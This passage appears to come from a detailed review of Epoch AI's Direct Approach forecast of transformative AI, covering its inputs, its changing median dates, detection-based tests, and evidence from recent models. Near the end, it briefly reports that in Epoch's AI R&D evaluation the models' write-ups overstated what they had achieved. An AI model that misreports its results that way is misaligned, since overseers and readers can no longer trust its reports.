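The likely explanation is that Epoch changed the model in October 2023 and never updated the appendix. The appendix's distribution has an 80% range of 34% to 91%, which Epoch's update log lists as the previous range. The appendix's estimate of algorithmic progress is even older. Its mean of 0.55 and standard deviation of 0.156 give a range of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year, which Epoch replaced in July 2023.

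The new spending figures come from the cost study, in which Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training had grown by 0.49 OOM a year across 124 systems, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. Narrowing that interval to 80% and converting it to percentages gives 146% to 246%. For the 25 largest systems, growth was only 0.2 OOM a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.4. This interval is the source of another range on the page, 25.9% to 151.3%, for historical growth in "large-scale training runs".

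Both growth rates have weaknesses for forecasting the cost of the largest run. The trend for all systems ends at a typical cost of about $80,000 in 2022, so the model applies the growth rate of fairly cheap systems to a run costing $61 million. For its best guess, the cost study used the slower growth rate of the most expensive runs. That guess started from $380 million in 2025 and grew by 0.2 OOM a year, which makes $6 billion in 2031, compared with $162 billion in the run above. But a few unusually expensive early systems, such as AlphaGo Zero, flatten the slower trend, and it can't last, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the largest ones.

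Later evidence mostly supports the change. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports that the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of two to three a year over eight years. The new range of 146% to 246% is equivalent to a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. That is still a little high, but the old range of 1.3 to 1.9 was clearly too low. In the run above, using the appendix's mean instead delays arrival from 2031 to 2033.

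Anyone who programs the model from the appendix should also correct three formulas:

- The cap on specialisation takes the maximum of the projected gain and 250-fold. It should take the minimum. As printed, hardware becomes at least 250 times better immediately.
- The formula for a chip's working life uses the ratio of this year's speed to last year's where it needs the growth rate. At 30% growth, this gives ten months instead of three years.
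- Algorithmic gains start in 2022, although Epoch states the compute requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms. This adds a free year of progress.

### The published dates

| Version | Median | Other results | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, February 2023 | About 2041, by a reader's account | 12% that TAI already existed | First forecast, with no update for TAI not having arrived |
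| Interactive model, 2023 | 2036 | 70% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | New model with separate inputs |
| Interactive model, early 2024 | 2033 | 10% by 2025, 42% by 2030, 71% by 2050, 79% by 2100 | Faster spending and algorithmic progress from October 2023 |
| Notebook, spring 2024 | 2054 | 10% by 2030, 43% by 2050, 83% by 2100 | Barnett had kept revising the inputs |
| Interactive model's page, November 2026 | 2029 | 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050, 91% by 2100 | No explanation in the update log |

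Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute got the 2036 figure by averaging five runs, because the random draws gave slightly different results each time. Which settings they used is uncertain, because Hadshar lists Epoch's algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in one table and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, with the same median beside both. Epoch switched from the second range to the first on 31 July 2023.

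*When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall 2024, in TIME) reported the early 2024 results of a 10% chance by 2025 and a median of 2033, and Convergence Analysis found the same that spring. At that point the notebook and the interactive model differed by 21 years, though both used the original scaling law.

The shift from 2033 to 2029 is harder to explain. The log ends in March 2024 and has no entry for it. An explainer, *when do experts think human level ai will be created*, still gave a median of about 2033 for the first quarter of 2025, which suggests the change came later. In November 2026, the page's 10th percentile was still 2025 and its 90th was 2084.

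Faster spending alone is unlikely to explain the change. It would bring early dates forward but barely affect the chance of TAI by 2100, which rose from 79% to 91%, because in a typical run spending approaches its ceiling by about 2040 even at the old rate. A lower compute requirement fits better. Two possible reasons for it, both guesses, are the corrected scaling law and the 5/7 rescaling. Epoch had told Convergence Analysis it intended to adopt the corrected law, although the page still shows the original constants. The rescaling's log entry is dated July 2023, but the chance of TAI by 2100 was about 80% both in Hadshar's runs and in early 2024, so the displayed results may not have included the rescaling by then.

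### How far the date moves when the inputs change

Convergence Analysis changed the two most subjective inputs in the interactive model, the horizon length and the slowdown factor. The effects of these changes on the date are easier to compare when each change is expressed in orders of magnitude of compute, using the original scaling law.

| Change | Effect on the compute bound | Median |
|---|---|---|
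| None (slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433) | | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | Up 2.5 OOM | 2039 |
| Horizon ten times as long | Up 6.5 OOM | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | Up 8 OOM | 2076 |

The first 2.5 orders of magnitude added to the compute requirement delay the median by six years, or 2.4 years each. The next four delay it by 18 years, and the last one and a half by 19, or nearly 13 years each. The delay per order of magnitude grows partly because the inputs approach their ceilings, as in the single run, and partly because the median counts every run, including the 21% that hadn't produced TAI by 2100 even at the default settings. A harder requirement adds runs to that group and moves the median towards runs that were already very late.

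Changes that made the median earlier had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could get was 2025, because the model assumes by default that TAI had not yet arrived. The medians it got spanned half a century, though none of the values it tried seemed wildly implausible to its researchers.

They tested the corrected scaling law in the notebook, since the interactive model didn't let users edit the constants.

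| Constants | Median requirement | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original | 10^36 FLOP | 10% | 43% | 83% | 2054 |
| Corrected | 10^34 FLOP | 19% | 62% | 89% | 2044 |
| Corrected, keeping the five outliers | 10^33 FLOP | 24% | 69% | 91% | 2040 |

The correction changes the forecast date by ten years, and a decision about five of the 245 training runs changes it by another four. Convergence Analysis found the direction worrying, because anyone who had relied on DeepMind's constants might be expecting TAI too late. It also cautioned that these dates show only roughly how the interactive model would respond.

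The tests with the interactive model mostly concern the compute requirement. The other inputs can be changed one at a time in the single run, which has a compute requirement of 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP.

| Input | Range tried | Year of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10^28 to 10^39 FLOP | 2026 to 2045 |
| Algorithmic progress towards TAI | 0.62 to 0.11 OOM a year | 2029 to 2033 |
| Spending growth | 246% to 146% a year | 2030 to 2031 |
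| Gains from specialised hardware | 0.25 to 0.04 OOM a year | 2030 to 2031 |
| Spending ceiling | 1.46% to 0.0137% of world output | 2031 to 2032 |

The date depends far more on the compute requirement than on any other input. Varying the requirement across the 80% interval from the previous section, after the update for TAI's non-arrival and the 5/7 rescaling, moves the date by 19 years, while varying any other input moves it by at most four. Most of the uncertainty in the date therefore comes from the horizon length, the slowdown factor and the scaling law, which determine the requirement. Better forecasts of spending or chip prices would do little to reduce it. They would matter more if the requirement were high, because the ceilings would then determine whether a training run ever meets it.

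All of these figures assume that AI doesn't speed up its own development. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, AI progress feeds back into research and investment. A commenter on Barnett's post tried compute requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP in that model and got dates of about 2029 and 2044. When the commenter doubled the returns to software research to better match the evidence on algorithmic progress, the dates became 2027 and 2033, so a 100,000-fold increase in required compute added only six years. Epoch concedes that models like its own can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

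### With the tournament forecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. Some of the questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar entered their answers to those questions into the interactive model and kept Epoch's settings for the other inputs.

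| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Current spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Spending growth a year | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
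| Forecasters' own chance by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth caused most of the difference from Epoch's dates, and algorithmic progress caused nearly as much. Spending had only a small effect in the single run, but the forecasters' growth rates are far outside the range tested there. At about 9% a year, spending on a $35 million training run grows to only about $300 million by 2050 and would take a century to reach a typical ceiling.

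Some forecasters argued that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets and that developers were running short of text. Others expected competition between rich companies, or between the United States and China, to drive spending up. The first group's case was reasonable when the tournament closed in October 2022. But growth of 6% to 20% a year is far below the doubling or tripling that Epoch later measured, so the dates of 2065 and 2052 now look too late for this reason alone.

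The disagreement about algorithms arises partly from measuring different things. The tournament asked forecasters how much more efficiently systems would learn to classify images in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, than AlexNet had in 2012. Efficiency had risen 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 OOM a year. A forecaster who expected that trend to continue would be at the top of the experts' range but still well below the 0.4 OOM a year that Epoch later took from a different study of computer vision. Several forecasters noted that few people still submitted results to the leaderboard that tracked this measure.

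As the last two rows of the table show, using the superforecasters' inputs lowers the chance of TAI by 2070 by 23 percentage points, from 76% to 53%. Their own forecast was another 49 points lower. The experts' inputs lower the chance by 11 points, and their own forecast was also 49 points below the result. A stricter definition explains some of the remaining gap, since the survey counted TAI only if world output in some year exceeded the previous record by more than 15%, while the model requires only enough compute to train the system. The forecasters may also have rejected Epoch's compute requirement, which these runs kept. People can therefore agree with the model about spending and algorithms and still reject its conclusion.

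### The same theory without technical progress

Liu used the same theory and the same scaling law and arrived at 2133. The calculation begins with GPT-4:

1. With a slowdown factor of 10 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1, GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP lets it survive for about 170 tokens, or 150 words.
2. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, which takes about 2 × 10^9 times the compute.
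3. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, the machine scientist would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of world output in 2023.
4. If humanity spent half of its output on the project every year, and output grew by 2% a year, it would finish paying after 110 years.

Liu compares spending half of world output to what the main combatants spent on the Second World War. Epoch's model typically caps spending at 0.14% of world output, yet the single run reaches Liu's requirement of 4 × 10^34 FLOP in 2035, almost a century earlier. The run includes two kinds of progress that Liu leaves out. By 2035, each dollar buys about 450 times as much computation as in 2023 and algorithms are about 1,500 times as efficient, which together lower the cost to roughly $150 billion.

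The slowdown factor matters nearly as much. Replacing Liu's value of 10 with Epoch's median of 53.1 cuts the cost about 50,000-fold, to $400 billion, even with 2023 hardware and algorithms. That is a very large sum for one training run, but less than half a percent of annual world output.

Liu meant the 2133 calculation to show that the first AI to match scientists won't simply be a larger GPT and will need something else, such as better data or a better architecture. Liu didn't offer the date as a forecast. Epoch's model counts such improvements as algorithmic progress, so the two results are compatible. The difference between them shows how much the earlier dates depend on researchers continuing to find these improvements.

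### The authors' own expectations

Epoch presents the model's outputs as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' overall views. When the model's median was 2033, Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch's researchers tended to expect slower progress than the model predicted. The median has since moved to 2029.

Individual views at Epoch also differed widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder who worked on the corrected scaling law, as someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

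## Testing the method against the models of 2023 to 2026

Under the scaling law, an ideal judge should identify the largest models of 2026 within about 100 tokens, and the median human judge should need a few thousand. Detection software can identify chat models within about 100 words. This matches the prediction but is only weak evidence for it, because the law describes raw models, trained only to predict text, and the same software usually classifies their text as human. The models' capabilities provide clearer evidence. Training runs have probably passed the worked example's estimate of 10^28 FLOP, yet AI agents still do worse than human researchers on open-ended projects. Writing a single paper that a median human judge can't tell from human work therefore seems too easy a test.

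### What the law predicts for current models

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The year-by-year projection above gave 5.9 × 10^26 for 2025, so its forecast of physical compute has held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, the top of the range Epoch entered into its model, and since 2023 chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch has not identified a run of that size, so 10^27 is a safer estimate.

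Better algorithms add to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates of how fast they improve. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about fourfold. At threefold a year, the gain over the four years since 2022 is 81-fold.

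Some estimates are much higher. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls, and the discussion of it mentions 16- to 26-fold drops per year at some score levels. But benchmark scores also rise when developers train a model on another model's answers or reward it for solving problems. Neither necessarily brings the model's writing closer to human text, so these figures shouldn't be used in the Direct Approach.

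The table gives the number of tokens each judge should need to reach 90% confidence. In each cell, the lower figure comes from DeepMind's original law and the higher from the corrected one.

| Training run | Ideal judge | Median human judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 to 21 | 670 to 1,100 |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 21 to 37 | 1,100 to 2,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 23 to 42 | 1,200 to 2,200 |
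| 10^27 FLOP with an 81-fold algorithmic gain | 45 to 92 | 2,400 to 4,900 |

With the algorithmic gain and the corrected scaling law included, the median human judge should need to read nearly a full paper to tell a 2026 model's text from a human's, while an ideal judge should still need only about 70 words.

### Detection software as a judge

Nobody can build the ideal judge, but several groups have measured how well software tells chat models from people at different lengths.

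*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three free detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. The human text came from Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, and the machine text came from two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The best detector, Binoculars, compares how predictable a passage is to two related language models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested commercial detectors on human text and text from four larger chat models. The test set included about 160 human passages of under 50 words and matching passages from each model. Pangram was the most accurate detector.

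The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, had ChatGPT write ten position papers and ran Pangram on them in windows of different sizes. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models who had written each of 36,427 documents, which averaged 751 words.

These results become comparable once we convert them into evidence per token. If evidence accumulates evenly, a detector uses

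½(z₁ + z₂)² nats,

where z₁ is the point on the standard bell curve with the share of machine text caught below it, and z₂ is the same for the share of human text cleared.

| Detector | Length | Machine text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 10 tokens | 11% | 6% | 0.005 |
| Binoculars (Janga and Zhan) | 200 tokens | 59% | 7% | 0.007 |
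| Pangram (Jabarian and Imas) | Under 50 words | 98% | 1% | At least 0.14 |
| Pangram (NeurIPS) | 50 words | 62% | 0.1%, assumed | 0.09 |
| Pangram (NeurIPS) | 100 words | 91% | 0.1%, assumed | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | About 750 words | 97% | 0.01% | At least 0.016 |

Pangram's rows are the ones to compare with the scaling law, which predicts a divergence of 0.08 to 0.14 nats per token for a raw model at GPT-4's scale and 0.04 to 0.08 at 10^27 FLOP. A detector can't use more evidence than the text contains, and Pangram surely misses some of it. Chat models must therefore be about as far from human writing as the law predicts for raw models, and probably further. The figures are rough because Jabarian and Imas chose Pangram's thresholds on the same passages they scored, and the NeurIPS chairs had only ten papers.

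The last row looks weak only because long documents are too easy to classify. Over 1,000 tokens, an ideal judge should gather at least 40 nats of evidence, enough to be practically never wrong. The few remaining errors are little help in estimating the divergence, so a useful test has to use short passages.

Binoculars is a much poorer judge. Under the corrected law, a raw model with Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens should diverge from human text by about 0.2 nats per token. Binoculars therefore uses at most about a thirtieth of the evidence, which means a slowdown factor of at least 30, close to that of an experienced human reader. The method assumes that a judge collects evidence at a steady rate, and Binoculars nearly does, at between 0.005 and 0.009 nats per token for every length from 10 to 200 tokens.

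Janga and Zhan also derive how long a passage must be for a detector that averages a score over tokens:

n = (1/ρ) × ((z_a σ₀ + z_b σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))².

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores of human and machine tokens, σ₀ and σ₁ are their spreads, and ρ is the share of tokens that count as independent evidence. The tolerated error rates determine z_a and z_b. Halving the gap between the averages quadruples the length required. For the simplest of the three detectors, which measures only the text's probability under GPT-2, the formula gives about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages while flagging 5% of human ones.

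A detector's error rate on long text may not hold for short text. At the same threshold, Binoculars wrongly flagged 7% of human passages at 200 tokens and 29% at 10 tokens.

On ordinary web text, the best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing, which was once the standard complaint about them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from a control period.

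### Better models are better judges

Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt and found a correlation of 0.94 between skill at detection and general capability. In a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o labelled the author correctly for 55% in 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 does so for 94%.

This matters because Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools. An expert who can paste a page into Fable 5.2 is no longer as slow a judge as the one in Epoch's poll, at least for text from chat models. Under the corrected law, replacing the median human judge with the ideal one multiplies the compute requirement by more than a billion. For "indistinguishable to an expert" to mean the same thing in 2026 as in 2023, a forecaster has to say whether the expert may use a detector.

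The newest models can also recognise machine ideas in human prose. In stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The skill is new and uneven, but it suggests that machine text differs from human text in content as well as phrasing. That difference doesn't necessarily mean the machine's ideas are worse.

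Scientific text is the relevant case for the worked example. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed single passages from mathematical papers written before ChatGPT, gave 15 models the rest of each paper, and asked them to write the missing passage in the same style. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that reads an image of the page caught 92% of leading models' proofs and 93% of their prose. Pangram 4, which reads text extracted from the PDF, caught only 32% of the proofs with its usual threshold and 66% with one adjusted for this material.

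So the best available judge usually needs one passage to tell a model's text from a human's, and a model falls far short of the paper-length criterion. But the detectors weren't picking out machine proofs by their errors, so a model can fail this test even when its mathematics is correct. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the proofs, correct machine proofs were only a few percentage points harder to detect than incorrect ones, and none of the detectors flagged an incorrect human proof.

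### Raw models look human to the same software

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had models continue the first sentences of human-written passages. The detector Pangram gave text from the base version of Llama 3 8B an average probability of 99% of being human, and another detector, GPTZero, gave it 97%. For the chat version, the figures were 17% and 30%.

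The scaling law predicts almost the reverse. An ideal judge should need only about nine tokens to detect a raw model this small, and a raw model trained on a thousand times the compute should be much harder to detect. Instead, the detectors accept the small raw model's text as human and flag text from the best chat models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond mostly to the effects of instruction tuning and to the context a passage continues.

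This doesn't show that the raw model's text would fool an ideal judge. Detectors learn from examples, and developers have had little reason to include text from raw models, which few people use. Detectors can also fail when the settings for choosing the next word change, whereas a judge who knew the model's exact probabilities would allow for the change. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tried 37 such settings, and changing the penalty for repetition alone took leading detectors from near-perfect to useless.

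The Direct Approach's main prediction remains largely untested, because none of these studies measured how much text from a large raw model a trained judge must read to tell it from human text.

### Why training for skill makes a model easier to detect

Training rewards a raw model only for matching how often humans give each answer, including wrong ones. If 60% of experts answer a question correctly, the model gets the lowest possible loss by answering it correctly 60% of the time.

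Developers then change the training target, using instruction tuning to train the model on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the raw model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the raw one. The best solution multiplies the raw model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

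If a right answer gets 4.2β more reward than a wrong one, its odds rise by a factor of e^4.2, or 67, which takes the model from 60% correct to 99%. The model is then much better than the experts and easier to tell apart from them. A judge who sees five right answers in a row should be 92% sure that the author is the model, because experts get five in a row only 8% of the time. The model's loss on the experts' answers also rises by 1.2 nats per question.

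Rewards also favour whatever style the graders like, and this makes a model easier to detect without making it more skilled. Several studies show the drift:

- In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), instruction tuning widened the gap between how surprising a model finds human text and how surprising it finds its own in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B was one of two exceptions.
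- A raw version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human variation in style in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025).
- *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with news writing. The newer chat models had a narrower vocabulary and range of grammar than the older models, and were no closer to journalists.
- Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The three companies' models presumably learned from much the same web, so differences in later training are a likely cause.

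Skill, by contrast, has improved. The leading score on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. DeepMind saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in 2017. A network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, but AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player.

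Easy detection therefore doesn't refute the scaling law, which applies before any of this training. Nor does it refute the argument that a model indistinguishable from humans is competent, since that argument doesn't imply that a distinguishable model is incompetent. But it does make the method less useful. Barnett and Besiroglu hoped for a measure that would show how far current models had come, but the models people use are doing worse on it as they improve. Compute spent on reinforcement learning also doesn't lower the loss on human text, so a run's total FLOP overstates its progress along the curve. The theory also risks becoming impossible to disprove. If we attribute every detection to later training, only raw models can count as evidence, and developers rarely release large ones.

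### Proofs beyond the experts, and research below them

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is about the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

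Claude can't have reached this result by imitating an expert's proof, because no expert had one. A human guided the approach, but it is still a clear case of competence without indistinguishability from human text. It is also evidence that the bound is loose in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof, so developers can reward correct reasoning directly instead of relying on ever better imitation.

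Models have done less well at other research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

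Epoch also found that the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch could compare the claims with the measured gains, but a reader who had only the write-up might have been satisfied, which is the weakness of judging science by its papers. The judges in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew the questions firsthand, so they were closer to the judge who can rerun the analysis than to the median reader in Epoch's poll.

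How much this counts against the compute figure depends partly on how fast algorithms have improved since 2022. If they have improved threefold each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 8 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a run of 5 × 10^27 is equivalent to about 4 × 10^29. The worked example's nominal bound, 2 × 10^29, lies between them. At the slower rate of 1.8 times a year, which Epoch uses for progress towards TAI, the two runs are equivalent to about 10^28 and 5 × 10^28, so both still reach the rescaled estimate of 10^28.

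If that estimate were right, models should already be doing most of a scientist's job. They are doing part of it, with spectacular results in mathematics, but the two tests of open-ended research suggest that the estimate is too low. The nominal bound may also be too low, and this will become more likely if training runs several times larger bring no great change. The most likely sources of error are the slowdown factor of 53 and the length of 5,600 tokens. With the same judge, Epoch's own median length of 21,000 tokens gives a requirement of 3 × 10^32 FLOP, and no model has been trained with close to that much compute.

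### AI-written papers in peer review

Conferences have unintentionally been running a rough version of the paper test. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis that found 21% of reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, were entirely machine-written. Very few papers were wholly AI-written, though 9% were more than half AI text.

The share has since risen quickly in some places. Pangram flagged every window of text in 273 of the 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. When the chairs tested the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, it flagged less than half of each one. After switching to smaller windows to avoid accusing people over a few sentences, the chairs rejected 178 papers and, for another 123, asked the authors to prove that they had done the writing.

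Huang and colleagues' detector flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the prose passages sampled from mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from almost none before 2023. This fits what authors themselves reported. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, authors acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints that month, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%.

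None of these figures measures a model's k-performance, because people chose the questions, and often supplied the ideas and corrected the drafts. They do show that conferences now reject papers over authorship separately from merit. The NeurIPS chairs rejected papers for breaking a rule about who writes them, and acknowledged that authors who use AI responsibly often look the same as those who don't. ICLR rejects papers for extensive undisclosed use of AI, and separately for false claims and invented references. Only rejections for false claims and invented references are evidence about whether a model can do science. To test the paper-length criterion, a conference would need to report how papers produced entirely by machines fare with reviewers who don't know their origin and who check the results.

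### How to run the back-tests proposed in 2023

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed tests on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go but gave no results, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the tests since. Chess would be a good place to start, because it has millions of recorded games and reliable ratings of players' strength.

1. Fix k before training anything. Barnett and Besiroglu's example uses 250 moves. If each player makes 40 moves in a game and nine games in ten should pass, k is about 380.
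2. Train models of many sizes to predict grandmasters' moves, without self-play or search, and fit a scaling law to their losses on games they haven't seen.
3. Set the slowdown factor to 1, since a computer can do the judging. The permitted divergence is then 1.76/250, or 0.0070 nats per move, and 0.0046 for the longer horizon.
4. Use the scaling law to find the compute at which the models reach that divergence.
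5. Train a separate program to tell the models' games from grandmasters' games, and count the moves it needs. This checks whether the loss predicts detectability at all.
6. Have the models play rated opponents, and compare the predicted compute with the least that anyone has needed for grandmaster strength by any method.

The fifth step matters most because post-training has prevented anyone from testing it properly on chat models. The number of moves should grow in inverse proportion to the reducible loss. If it levels off as the models improve, they have a persistent fault that doesn't show up in the average loss. The sixth step would show whether a model that lasts 250 moves plays like a grandmaster, and by how many orders of magnitude imitation overshoots. The size of the overshoot could replace the 5/7 in Epoch's rescaling, at least for games.

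Tic-tac-toe allows a test that is impossible with text. The experimenter can write a program to play the part of the human, with known probabilities for every move, and calculate the true entropy exactly. Comparing that entropy with the floor of the fitted curve would show how far the extrapolated E can be trusted. The game is too simple to teach us much about compute, since a small table can hold a complete strategy. But the compute estimate depends so much on E that this experiment might be more useful than the larger one on Go.

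The same design would work for text. Raw models with published losses exist in several sizes, and someone could train a detector on their output and measure how many tokens it needs for each. This would test the law more fairly than anything done so far with commercial software.

### What forecasters anchor on now

Many forecasters now use quantities that they can observe directly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue AI companies earn, and METR's time horizons. These measures apply to the models people use, so they capture gains from reinforcement learning that the loss on human text misses, and forecasters can find out within months that a trend has broken. They also don't require anyone to guess the entropy of English. However, forecasters who use them mostly have to choose the threshold for TAI by judgment,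 whereas the Direct Approach tried to calculate it. A trend in time horizons doesn't show whether TAI needs tasks of a month or of ten years, and a rise of 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index gives no date without a score that counts as transformative. Estimates of coding speed-up also depend on which programmers and tasks a study covers, and revenue depends on prices and on how quickly companies adopt a product.
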